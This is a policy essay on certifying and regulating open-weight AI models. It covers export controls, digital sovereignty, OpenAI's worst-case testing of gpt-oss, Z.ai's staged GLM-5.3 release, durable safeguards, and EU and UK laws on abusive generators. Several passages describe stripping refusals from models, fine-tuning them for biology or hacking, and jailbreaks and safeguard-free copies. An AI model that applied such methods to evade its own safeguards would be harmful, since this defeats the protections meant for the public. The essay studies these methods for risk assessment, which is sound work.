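
The American Export Administration Regulations generally do not apply to published software and technology. An item counts as "published" once people can obtain it, for instance from an open website, without restrictions on passing it on.

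The department kept this principle in its first rule on model weights, in January 2025. The rule required licences to export the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) notes that it did not cover published weights. It also did not cover closed models less powerful than the best open-weight one, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Each stronger open release would therefore have freed more closed models from control, much as happens under the security exemption in the EU's Code of Practice.

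The department reasoned that the benefits of allowing developers to publish weights without a licence outweighed the risks at the time. Backlash against SB 1047 was one reason for the exclusion, according to another Just Security article. In May 2025 the department told its officials not to enforce the rule. That August, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios suggested that the government opposed export controls on open-weight models, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025).

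If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights on 9 June, they would probably have fallen outside the export rules as published material by the evening of 12 June. Even if the letter had been valid, it was addressed to Anthropic, which could have closed only its own service and download page. A company in Toronto that had downloaded the weights on Wednesday would have received no letter and could have kept running the model all weekend, and the jailbreak would still have worked on its copy.

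WilmerHale warns that the exclusion of open-weight models from the export rules depends on their licence terms. If a licence forbids people to pass the file on, the weights may not count as published. A licence that expired after four years might raise the same doubt, and so could bring the model back under the rules. The department could then punish some later exports, but the file would be no easier to retrieve.

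An order would be far more effective before the weights are published. Moonshot announced its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and released the weights on 27 July, according to Sharma (2026) in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*. During those eleven days, Moonshot could still have withheld the weights, and a government with authority over the company could have ordered it to. An American order to withhold weights would raise a constitutional question because it is unclear whether weights are speech, as Vagle (2026) observes in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*.

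### Where export controls can still work

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, but argues that export controls can still reduce the risks, though only at the right chokepoints. A chokepoint is a place where something must pass through a few companies that a government can identify.

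Hardware is the most obvious candidate. The largest open models need many advanced chips, and very few companies can make these chips or the machines that manufacture them. A group abroad that has downloaded such a model but cannot buy enough chips may be able to run only a few copies at once. Another article on Just Security finds that controls on advanced chipmaking equipment still impose meaningful costs and delays. It adds that export controls may gain time but cannot determine who leads in AI when open-weight releases spread innovation across every continent.

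Chip controls can reduce how much AI a country runs, but they affect every model alike, so a regulator could not use them to retire just the one model whose certificate had lapsed. They also do little about models that can run on a gaming computer, which make up most downloads.

The government could also act through commercial hosts, since a cloud company can stop serving a particular model and knows who its customers are. But the department argued in June that giving access to a model exports it, and that argument is weaker for a published model. Anyone can already obtain the weights lawfully, so the government would probably need a different legal power to forbid a host from running them for foreigners.

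### Protection from somebody else's switch

On 12 June, businesses outside the United States that had started to rely on Fable 5 lost it overnight because of a US government decision, made for reasons that even Anthropic did not fully know. They had broken no rule and had nobody to appeal to. This is the danger of relying on a model that somebody else can switch off. If they had been running an open-weight model on their own machines, a US government order could not have interrupted it.

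China's Z.ai advertised this advantage the day after the order. The Lawfare article reports that it released GLM-5.2 under a permissive licence and promised access without borders to a model that any company could run on its own hardware. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published an open model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Z.ai's promise shows that it expected customers to care about being cut off. The timing does not prove that the order drove anyone to open models, because neither developer could have built its model in a day or two.

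If a ministry uses a model to sort emergency calls or process pensions, whoever can turn the model off has power over part of the state. *Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) asks what a ban on open-weight models would look like, whether anyone could implement it, and how it would affect digital sovereignty, a country's control over the technology it depends on. Countries with leading AI companies can treat these as questions about safety. For most others, a successful ban would mean renting their most capable models from an American or Chinese company, on terms that a foreign government could change overnight.

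The same reasoning applies to certificates. Suppose a European certificate for a system built on an open-weight model lapses in 2031, and a hospital in Nairobi is still using a copy. The hospital may have tested the system itself and may have no replacement, and it never agreed to let a European body decide when its software should stop. Its ability to keep using the system is a benefit of open weights that any account of their risks has to include.

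China might stop providing new open models. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, cites a Reuters report that China's Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. The options included barring public release. Nine days after the report, President Xi Jinping called for more open source, but in the same speech he also called for security and "controllability". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concludes that China has not yet decided how to balance these goals.

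In October Beijing announced draft export controls. CNAS said these signalled a possible shift in China's long-standing embrace of open-weight models, and analysed what this means for AI sovereignty in *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*. Such controls could stop Rio from getting the next version of Qwen, but not from using the one it has. Users can keep a published model, but it becomes less valuable each month if better models appear and they cannot get them.

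Holding the weights does not make a government fully independent. Sharma compares the free Chinese models to Huawei's earlier approach to telecoms networks, in which the supplier profits from dependence on everything around the product. A city that downloads a Chinese model but runs it on a Chinese company's cloud can still be cut off, by a Chinese company instead of an American one. To avoid both risks, it needs its own machines and engineers to run the model, and for the largest models it also needs chips that the United States may refuse to sell.

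Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) argues that the United States should make safer ones a national priority so that it does not leave the field to China. Better American models would give foreign governments more choice, and American developers could take more care before publishing. But once published, the American models would be as hard to withdraw as the Chinese ones, and foreign governments would want them partly for that reason.

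This makes an effective expiry date harder to sell as well as to build. To stop copies abroad, some company or government would have to hold a switch that worked on other people's machines, which the first draft of SB 1047 seemed to require. After June 2026, a foreign ministry has good reason to choose a model without such a switch.

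## Assessing a model before its weights are published

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can still retrain the model, delay its release or keep it private. This is a strong reason to tie certification to the decision to publish.

A release assessment is an evaluation that informs the decision whether to publish a model's weights. It is harder than a notified body's assessment of a pacemaker, because the assessor has to judge what other people could turn the model into, using tools that may not exist yet, for as long as anyone keeps a copy. OpenAI attempted part of this for gpt-oss in 2025. In 2026 Z.ai took a different approach with GLM-5.3 and let security specialists use the model before the public could download it.

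### gpt-oss: testing the worst version

OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and a smaller version on 5 August 2025. Until then, developers of open models had mostly reported how often their models refused unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) object that this tests the model as released, whereas a determined attacker will alter it. OpenAI therefore altered the larger model before publishing it. Its researchers made unpublished versions that almost never refused, trained them to be as capable as possible in biology or in hacking, and tested the results.

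The researchers assumed an attacker who had technical expertise and millions of dollars for computing but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They left out AI self-improvement, a third danger that OpenAI tracks, because they considered gpt-oss far from a worrying level of that ability.

The researchers wanted to know whether an altered gpt-oss would reach "High", a danger level in OpenAI's safety policy. A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The researchers also wanted to measure marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds beyond what people can already do with existing models and tools. They compared the altered model with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below High, and with three open-weight models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

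When Wallace and colleagues ran OpenAI's own biology tests on an altered, near-final version of gpt-oss, it beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the rest. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports results for the release version, along with human scores for comparison. In those results, o3 was ahead on that test too.

| Biology test | Human score | AI models, including altered gpt-oss |
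|---|---|---|
| Correcting errors in published laboratory procedures | 42% (median expert), 54% (expert consensus) | Below both |
| Correcting errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% (80th-percentile expert) | Below |
| Practical knowledge that is hard to look up | 63% (80th-percentile expert), 80% (expert consensus) | Above the first, not above the second |
| Solving problems in virology experiments | 40% (average) | Above |

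The models did well on questions they could answer from text and worse at working out why an experiment had failed. This weakness was one reason OpenAI placed the altered gpt-oss below High.

In further tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, the altered gpt-oss scored on average about three to five points above DeepSeek R1-0528 and close to o3. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out partway through the assessment, too late for SecureBio's tests, but OpenAI later tested them itself and found them competitive with the altered gpt-oss. The marginal risk of gpt-oss had therefore fallen before OpenAI published it, although the model had not changed.

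The extra training made little difference to the model's hacking ability. On professional-level security puzzles, the altered model scored three percentage points below o3, and no model completed any of five simulated network attacks without help. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of a program, but would probably attract attention on a live system.

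OpenAI asked SecureBio, the evaluation group METR and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its methods. They saw an early draft and some unpublished details, and questioned OpenAI's researchers for an hour. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they had marked as highly urgent. For example, it added a laboratory test whose answers were not online. The reviewers also recommended that every test use a stronger set-up, in which the model makes several attempts and the best one counts. OpenAI declined because it expected little gain.

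OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the altered model did not reach High in either field. This conclusion and the small difference from other open models contributed to the decision to publish. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability.

The comparison with other open models probably overstated the marginal risk of gpt-oss, because OpenAI did not alter those models as it had altered gpt-oss. But the assessment could also have underestimated what gpt-oss can do, because Wallace and colleagues had fairly little specialised training data and used simple tools. They warn that a more elaborate set-up might bring out greater capabilities. A certificate based on their work could have stated that a well-funded team using the methods of August 2025 had failed to bring gpt-oss to High, but not that every later attempt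 would fail.

### GLM-5.3: partners first, weights last

On 14 August 2026, Z.ai introduced GLM-5.3 but held back the weights. The company warned that the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and said it would wait two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reported that Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly citing safety as its reason for delaying open weights.

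Z.ai writes in its *GLM-5.3* documentation that it added exercises in finding vulnerabilities to the model's training and expected some improvement, but was surprised by how fast the model progressed. On ExploitBench, a test of exploiting real flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, against 24.4% for its predecessor, GLM-5.2. On another test, it completed 105 exploitation tasks within two hours, compared with 29 for GLM-5.2. The best closed models were still well ahead on both tests, but GLM-5.3 narrowly beat the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI at finding flaws in source code, the step before exploiting them.

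Z.ai released the model in three steps, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which it wrote with Concordia AI. First, vetted security partners evaluated the model in controlled settings. Z.ai then opened it to more users, including through an API (a connection that lets customers' software send requests to the company's machines). Finally, it published the weights on 28 August, after finishing its safety evaluations and preparations.

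During the first two steps, Z.ai could have cut off a partner, changed the safeguards or cancelled the release. Defenders also had a chance to find flaws before attackers could download the model. Security teams in China had been using Z.ai's models to examine real software since GLM-5.2, and after expert review they had identified 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects. Z.ai rated 1,097 of these as medium to high severity, and the oldest had gone unnoticed for about 40 years.

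Two weeks is a short time in which to repair so much software. Z.ai had also announced the length of the delay before it had the results of the extra evaluation. It could presumably have extended the delay if the results had been bad, but a certifier would normally wait for them before setting a date. The documentation and Z.ai's *GLM-5.3* model card on Hugging Face give scores for the model that Z.ai released, but neither reports a test of a version altered for misuse, which was central to OpenAI's assessment.

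Since 28 August, the public has had the same access as partners. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary restrictions with the permanent ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. Z.ai kept one condition in the licence, which requires a company with annual revenue above $10 billion to pass a security review before offering GLM-5.3 to others as a service, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). This condition covers large cloud companies, which are among the users least likely to carry out attacks.

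The model's size has probably slowed its spread more than the licence has. It has 753 billion parameters, and KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) puts the minimum for running it at 217 gigabytes, far beyond an ordinary gaming computer. Even so, the model card shows 410,074 downloads in a month and lists 37 compressed versions. By October, researchers had used the model to build the Firefox attacks, and somebody had published the safeguard-free version, which Hugging Face then removed.

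### Green, yellow and red zones

Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones before release. A model in the green zone can be released with open weights, basic safety practices and documentation. A model qualifies only if its remaining risk is broadly acceptable, and so is the risk from versions that other people might make from it, including versions without safeguards. OpenAI's worst-case tests would help to assess the risk from these modified versions, but ordinary tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests would not.

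In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only if the developer and the hosting platforms take extra measures. The developer can release the model in stages, give access only to vetted researchers, or offer it through an API while deciding whether to publish the weights. A model enters the red zone when it crosses a "red line", an outcome the framework treats as unacceptable in a field such as biological threats or hacking. The developer must then suspend the release until the model is evaluated again.

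To set the limits, assessors consider who might misuse the model, the settings in which people could run it, and the most a capable attacker could do with it. They weigh these against society's ability to withstand the harm. For example, a country can tolerate a model with more knowledge of biology if companies that make DNA to order check what their customers are buying. The same weights could therefore be acceptable in one country and not in another, or become acceptable as defences improve. Since published weights become available in every country at once, an assessor would have to focus mainly on the places with the weakest defences.

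Tse and colleagues set lower limits for open-weight models than for closed ones. Most people could not remove a large model's safeguards themselves, but one professional team can do it and publish the result for everyone else. An assessor who considers only what an average user could do would miss this risk.

Under the framework, the response to a model that moves into the red zone after release "must shift to ecosystem-level responses", because the developer cannot reverse the release. Others can then take measures such as restricting copies on hosting sites, repairing software flaws faster, and sharing warnings among researchers. Once the weights are published, a red classification can no longer keep the model out of attackers' hands and can only help people prepare for attacks.

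A yellow-zone model is often tolerable because its developer controls access to it, and this control ends when the weights are published. A developer should therefore publish such a model only after it has become green, either because the developer has made it safer or because society is better prepared. Tse and colleagues accept that many yellow-zone controls stop working on release. They present GLM-5.3 as an example of choosing the right release channel, but do not say in that example which zone the model had reached by 28 August. Z.ai helped to write the framework, so its release of the model is also weak evidence that the zones would restrain a developer who wanted to publish.

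### What the assessment has to add up

A simple calculation shows how much of a model's lifetime an assessor has to consider. Suppose that a newly published model creates risk at a rate of 1 unit a month, and that the rate falls in proportion to use, which halves every 18 months. After *t* months the rate is 2^(−*t*/18) units a month. The total over the model's whole life is 18 ÷ ln 2, or about 26 units. The numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured a model's risk this way, and some models fall out of use much faster than others.

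About 15.7 of the 26 units of risk fall in the first two years. Ending all use at month 24, if that were possible, would avoid the other 10.3. A certificate that lapsed then would avoid none of that risk for copies that stay in use. If the lapse persuaded half of the users to stop, and they were as likely to misuse the model as the others, it would avoid about 5.2 units. But the users most likely to stop are hospitals and banks, which were not the main worry.

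A four-year certificate would do even less. About 4.1 units would remain by month 48, so a perfect recall on the day of expiry would still come too late for 84% of the risk.

If precautions before publication, such as leaving out a dangerous ability, reduced the risk by 40% throughout the model's life, they would avoid about 10.4 of the 26 units. Switching off every copy in the world after two years would avoid the same amount, but would need the cooperation of the people who hold the copies. Delaying publication only postpones the 26 units unless somebody uses the time to improve the model or the defences against it.

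The calculation so far holds the risk per remaining user constant, but better tools could make the same weights more useful to an attacker every year. The next table adds monthly growth in that risk.

| Monthly growth in risk per remaining user | Lifetime total | Avoided by ending all use at month 24 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 26 units | 10.3 units |
| 2% | 53 units | 34 units |
| 3% | 112 units | 90 units |
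| 4% | No limit | No limit |

The total risk is finite only if the danger from each remaining user grows by less than about 3.9% a month, because users then leave faster than the remaining ones become more dangerous. In reality, something would eventually stop the growth, such as better defences or the disappearance of the last copies. But even at 3% growth, 81% of the risk comes after the first two years, so the assessor's answer depends mostly on guesses about a period that nobody can test.

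This supports tying certification to the decision to publish, because a refusal or an improvement at that point affects the whole total. Such a certificate would be demanding, since an assessment of only the first year would cover 9.6 of the 26 units, even without any growth.

### Abilities that appear after release

A sceptic could argue that if later tools and training can make a model more dangerous, an assessment made at release will go out of date, and only repeated assessments can keep up.

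GLM-5.3 is good evidence for the sceptic's premise. Z.ai built it on the same base model as GLM-5.2, whose weights had been public since June, and every improvement came from later training. Anyone assessing GLM-5.2 on its release would have had to foresee that further training could more than double its ExploitBench score within about two months. Few outsiders could have matched Z.ai's training, but OpenAI's assessment assumed an attacker with millions of dollars, and some governments have much more. Extra training had hardly improved gpt-oss's hacking, so a reassuring result for one model does not carry over to another.

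Even the best current tests cannot rule out every danger. The machine-learning professor David Krueger told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that tests can reveal danger in an AI system but "cannot show that it is safe" (quoted in Zhang, 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*). That month, Anthropic acknowledged that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic can restrict that model if it turns out to have this capability, but the publisher of an open-weight model would have to accept the uncertainty permanently.

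If a model is reassessed after publication, a bad result in the second year comes too late to stop the release. Repeated assessments are still useful for warning users and hosting sites, and they can change the decision about the next model, particularly when the developer plans to build it on the same base. Tse and colleagues recommend new tests whenever the developer changes the training, the tools or the way it releases a model. But repeated testing does not replace a safety margin at the time of publication, when the developer can still withhold the model.

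A certificate could at least state what the assessor assumed about the attacker. Zhang argues that developers often describe their imagined attacker too vaguely for anyone to compare their results. Zhang proposes describing the attacker before testing begins, as medical researchers register the design of a trial in advance. The description covers six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Time deserves particular care for open weights, because an attacker who has downloaded the file can work on it for years without anybody cutting off access.

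A certificate for gpt-oss might then have described the attacker it covered as a skilled team with a budget in the millions and a particular set of tools. If the training such an attack requires later became ten times cheaper, readers could see that the certificate no longer covered the attackers they had in mind. That would be a better reason to distrust it than an expiry date printed four years earlier.

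### Marginal risk and a baseline that keeps moving

Developers often defend a release by arguing that its marginal risk is low. If attackers can already get an equally capable model elsewhere, withholding another prevents little harm and denies everyone else its benefits.

The argument is strong when better models appear every few months. In the calculation above, another company might be going to publish an equally dangerous model three months later, whatever the first developer does. Attackers could then use either model, so the first release would add only the risk of those three months, about 2.8 units instead of 26. The harm that people could do only with an old model also shrinks as alternatives appear.

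The result of an assessment depends on what the assessor compares the model with. Zhang notes that comparisons of marginal risk need a shared baseline, which is often hard to establish. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with both open and closed models. Even when an open model matches o3 on a test, the risks can differ, because OpenAI can monitor how people use o3, block them or withdraw o3. People who would have given up when o3 refused them might succeed with an altered copy of gpt-oss.

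Tse and colleagues would base the depth of an assessment on how the model compares with the best closed models. A model ahead of the best closed models would need the most intensive testing and an outside audit, while one far behind would need only a light check. This comparison can be hard to make, as with GLM-5.3, which was slightly ahead at finding flaws but well behind at exploiting them. An assessor who used only one of these tests could have justified either a demanding assessment or a fairly ordinary one, depending on the test. It is safer to base the depth of the assessment on the most worrying result.

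Small increases in danger compound when every developer argues that its own model adds only a little. If ten companies in turn publish a model that is 5% more dangerous than the last, each can show that it adds only 5%, but the total danger grows by 63%. Each release also raises the baseline for judging the next one, which makes the next one easier to justify. The releases of Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking made gpt-oss look less significant, and gpt-oss could then do the same for its successors.

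Wallace and colleagues warned of this sequence themselves and advised developers to consider absolute risk as well. OpenAI did so by assessing whether the altered model reached High, a level that does not depend on what competitors publish. Tse and colleagues also recommend periodically reviewing whether a series of acceptable releases has added up to an unacceptable risk. A certificate for open weights would need to cover both marginal and absolute risk. A low marginal risk could justify publishing a model below the fixed limit, but should not justify publishing one above it.

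Under that rule, a careful developer would have to hold back a model above the limit even if a similar open model were already available. This would prevent little harm and leave users with the less careful developer's version. But without the rule, it is hard to see how the limit could still constrain developers after the first company had crossed it.

### Safeguards meant to last

A developer could publish with more confidence if some safeguards were certain to keep working once other people had the weights. Users can switch off filters that check requests and answers, because these filters run outside the model. Refusal training changes the weights themselves, but attackers can usually undo it with little effort. Tse and colleagues report the same weakness in many methods for making a trained model forget dangerous knowledge. They add that tests of these methods can make a safeguard look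 more durable than it is.

The most promising approach is to keep dangerous material out of the training data. Casper and colleagues describe work by O'Brien and others in which filtering the data took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. The resulting models knew much less about biological dangers, and attackers found it harder to teach the models this material. This approach suits open weights because users cannot extract knowledge that the model never learned.

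OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss was less encouraging. The company filtered harmful material out of the training data and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. Wallace and colleagues then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut this way. They expected o4-mini to do better at biology, but the two scored about the same.

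These findings do not necessarily conflict. When half of a dataset is removed, a model may still learn most of what it needs from the other half. Casper and colleagues suggest that the details of the filtering matter a great deal, and that removing material on a whole scientific field works better than removing a narrow topic. They also note that developers often publish too little about their filters for anyone to compare them properly. An assessor should therefore credit a filter only after testing the finished model.

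Filtering also has limits that better implementation would not remove. A model that has never learned a dangerous procedure may still be able to follow one that a user pastes in. Much of the knowledge that helps an attacker break into a system also helps a defender repair it. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities because that makes it useful to security teams. Filtering out this knowledge would have removed part of the reason for building the model.

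A safeguard can be worth having even if it eventually fails. In the basic calculation, one that prevented all misuse for a year and then failed completely would avoid 9.6 units and leave 16.4. An assessor would need evidence of how long a safeguard is likely to hold, and hardly any exists yet. Designing the weights to stop working after a certain date could also limit the total, if engineers could make it reliable.

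### Who could refuse

At present the developer nearly always decides whether to publish a model's weights. It knows the model best and can test it before anyone else, but it also has the most to gain from publishing. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point out that a company can freely publish a model after very little testing, even if another company would consider it too dangerous. They found no common standard for deciding which models are safe to release. To show how little voluntary policies guarantee, they cite Meta, which published the weights of its most advanced models in 2025 without a public assessment against its own safety framework. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice send the AI Office a pre-market report, but the report does not need the office's approval.

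Özcan and colleagues would make openness depend on demonstrated safety, with several levels of access instead of a choice between open and closed. A developer could move a model to a more open level as evidence accumulated. This is close to what Z.ai did with GLM-5.3, although two weeks leaves little time to gather evidence. The proposal also reverses the usual order of certification, in which a product gets full access to the market first and may lose it later. The reversed order makes much more sense for open weights, because a developer can easily widen access but cannot narrow it once the weights are published.

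Independent auditors could check whether the evidence was good enough. The reviewers of gpt-oss improved OpenAI's tests, but OpenAI selected the reviewers, chose which half of their recommendations to follow, and decided for itself whether to publish. For a certificate to work as a condition of publishing, the auditor would need the power to refuse it. The auditor would also need full access to the weights, enough time and computing power to alter the model as an attacker would, and income that did not depend on granting the certificate. Very few organisations could do this today, and an auditor that held a copy of a dangerous unpublished model would be a target for theft.

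A state could give an auditor's refusal legal force or decide for itself whether the weights may be published. According to Zhang, American and British government bodies have recognised that restricting the release of weights is one of the strongest safeguards. But neither government has a clear procedure for moving from a worrying test result to a restriction. Officials who learned of a dangerous model a week before its release might have to improvise, as the US Commerce Department did with Fable 5.

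In the United States, a law requiring a licence to publish weights could conflict with the First Amendment, which protects free speech. American courts are especially suspicious of rules that require government permission to publish. Vagle argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections, whether or not weights count as speech. These protections are typically narrow and clear criteria, a short deadline for the official decision and prompt review by a judge.

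Under these protections, a regulator could probably not hold back a model indefinitely just because its long-term risk was uncertain, even though the calculation above shows that the uncertainty may be most of the problem. It would have to point to specific evidence, such as an altered version of the model that exceeded a defined danger level. OpenAI's tests could supply such evidence. A decision based on a general worry about tools that might exist in 2030 would be much harder to defend in court.

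China's government faces fewer legal obstacles. Webster observes that it could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, by law or by other means. He infers that officials did not regard the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. Open releases also win China users and goodwill abroad, help its start-ups attract money and staff, and let foreigners run Chinese models on their own machines when Chinese companies lack the chips to serve them.

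Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would change the government's mind, because it already watches the domestic internet closely. He thinks hacking threats to Chinese interests might. His article appeared on 17 August 2026, while Z.ai was still holding back GLM-5.3. It released the weights eleven days later. The government evidently allowed this release too, but it published no rule that developers could use to predict its next decision. The export controls it drafted in October suggest its position could change.

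A refusal in one country would also bind only developers that country can regulate. If an American auditor had refused to certify gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI would have kept its weights private, but Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking would still have been available to download. The refusal would have prevented the small risk that gpt-oss added to the risk from those models. Refusing to certify a model well ahead of every open competitor would have prevented far more.

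## Laws that bind those who host, hold or use copies

A country that cannot stop a foreign developer from publishing a model can still regulate people within its borders who host, keep or run it. Lawmakers and regulators have used such rules mainly against sexual images and the misuse of personal data. None of these rules concerns expired certificates, but they show how far a country can regulate copies of a model after its release.

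### A British offence of possessing a model

The strictest approach is to criminalise possession of the file. In February 2025 the British government introduced the Crime and Policing Bill, which contained an offence of making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering to supply a "CSA (child sexual abuse) image-generator", with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The definition covered anything made or adapted to create such images or help create them, including programs and electronic information.

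Possession is enough under this wording, so a prosecutor does not have to show that the defendant produced an image or gave the file to anyone. Weights stored unused on a disk count as electronic information. But somebody must have made or adapted the file to produce abuse images. Stable Diffusion 1.5, the image generator that Runway withdrew in 2024, was built for pictures of every kind, so merely possessing an ordinary copy would not be an offence, but possessing a version fine-tuned on abuse images would be.

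The Internet Watch Foundation is a British charity that works to remove child sexual abuse images from the internet. Its *AI CSAM Report 2026* (2026) covers fine-tuning and low-rank adaptation (LoRA) among the ways offenders generate these images. A LoRA is a small file of adjustments that a user loads alongside an ordinary model. The bill's wording suits LoRAs well, because the police can treat the LoRA as the illegal generator without criminalising everyone who has the ordinary model.

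Even this narrow offence needed an exception, because a developer that tests whether its model can produce abuse images may itself be committing a crime. In November 2025 the government proposed an amendment that would let it authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations to run such tests. The final act may differ from the bill, and British offences often take effect only when ministers make separate regulations, so anyone relying on this offence would need to check the act's wording and whether the offence is in force.

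The EU is moving in the same direction. According to *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026) by INHOPE, an international network of reporting hotlines, the European Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed in June 2026 on a revised directive that addresses AI systems specifically designed or adapted to produce child sexual abuse material. They still have to adopt it formally, and each member state must then write it into national law.

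### The EU ban on nudification tools

Since 2 December 2026, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited placing on the market, putting into service or using an AI system that makes realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without their explicit consent, for example by "undressing" them in a photograph. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which also postponed the Act's high-risk rules, added this ban. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*.

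A provider breaks the ban if it supplies a system intended for making such images. It also does so if it has not built in adequate safeguards and people can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from the system "without requiring significant technical modification". A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the forbidden purpose, so a newspaper that retouches landscapes with a poorly protected image editor does not break it.

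Providers cannot use a free licence as a defence, but the law makes some allowance for open releases. When people get round the safeguards, the provider must take corrective measures that are reasonable for the way it distributed the system, and the preamble gives open-source release as an example. For an open release, that probably means correcting the next version and warning the sites that host the old one. The preamble's suggested safeguards include cleaning the training data and training the model to refuse.

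Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, reports a warning from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch that making open-source developers liable for every conceivable misuse would paralyse free research and leave the market to a few large companies. Köver thinks the new rules meet this concern, because anyone who deliberately removes the safeguards from an open model is responsible for the result as a new system.

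The text seems less favourable to the original developer than that. Deleting one line of code to disable a filter is hardly a significant technical modification, and the developer who supplied the system may still be liable. Retraining the model on thousands of new images would probably be significant. Loading someone else's LoRA falls somewhere between the two. The Commission has published draft guidelines on the ban and is taking comments until 8 January 2027.

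The ban also leaves gaps for copies already in circulation. Private users are not deployers, so a man who uses a downloaded generator at home to make a fake nude from a photograph of his neighbour appears to fall outside the AI Act's ban on use, although he may be committing a crime under national law. Sites that pass on old systems may also fall outside the ban, because "placing on the market" means only the first supply. Köver writes that companies had until 2 December to adapt their systems, which suggests that providers cannot keep supplying their earlier systems unchanged. It is less clear that this deadline binds an unrelated site that hosts a copy of a 2022 system.

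Hosts keep the protection from liability they had before the ban, because the AI Act, in Osborne Clarke's text, leaves unchanged the liability rules of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Under those rules, a host is generally not liable for illegal material uploaded by users until it learns of the material, and must then act quickly to remove it. A complaint about a particular nudification tool can therefore put a host under pressure, but the host does not have to check every file in advance.

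On the day the ban took effect, the European Commission sent its first requests for information to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta, the companies through which most people find apps. It sent none to model-sharing sites, although Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, had reported in July that the tools need not be apps and that many were available on Hugging Face. The ban can apply to those tools too, because it covers any AI system.

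National authorities share enforcement with the AI Office. In Germany, the federal network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, is responsible and has received more than 40 new posts for its AI work, according to Köver. Tech Policy Press' *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers But Enforcement Remains Unclear*, written while the ban was still under negotiation, called enforcement the real challenge because so many authorities have to coordinate.

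Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) show in *Targeted and Ignored* that these authorities will have to look at small sites, often offshore, where most of the harm occurs. The researchers searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50 members, 46 of them women, depicted in deepfake pornography or associated with it. The strongest duties in EU law, however, apply only to the largest platforms. The policy brief recommends that the rules expressly cover the misuse of open-weight models, and that web hosts, payment companies and domain registrars check whom they are serving.

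### DeepSeek: acting against the app

Data protection authorities in three countries acted against the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025. DeepSeek had published the weights of its R1 model on 20 January under the MIT licence, and it also offered a chatbot through a website and a phone app.

On 28 January, Italy's data protection authority asked the companies behind the chatbot what they did with personal data. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January, the authority ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data. By then the app had disappeared from the Italian app stores.

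DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app in South Korea on 15 February at the request of the Personal Information Protection Commission. People who had already installed it could keep using it, and the website still worked. The commission reported in April that DeepSeek had sent users' data to companies in China and the United States without consent. The app returned to South Korean app stores later that month.

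Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, asked DeepSeek in May to stop unlawfully transferring German users' data to China or to remove its app from German stores. DeepSeek did neither, and on 27 June Kamp reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the Digital Services Act. The two companies then had to decide whether to remove it.

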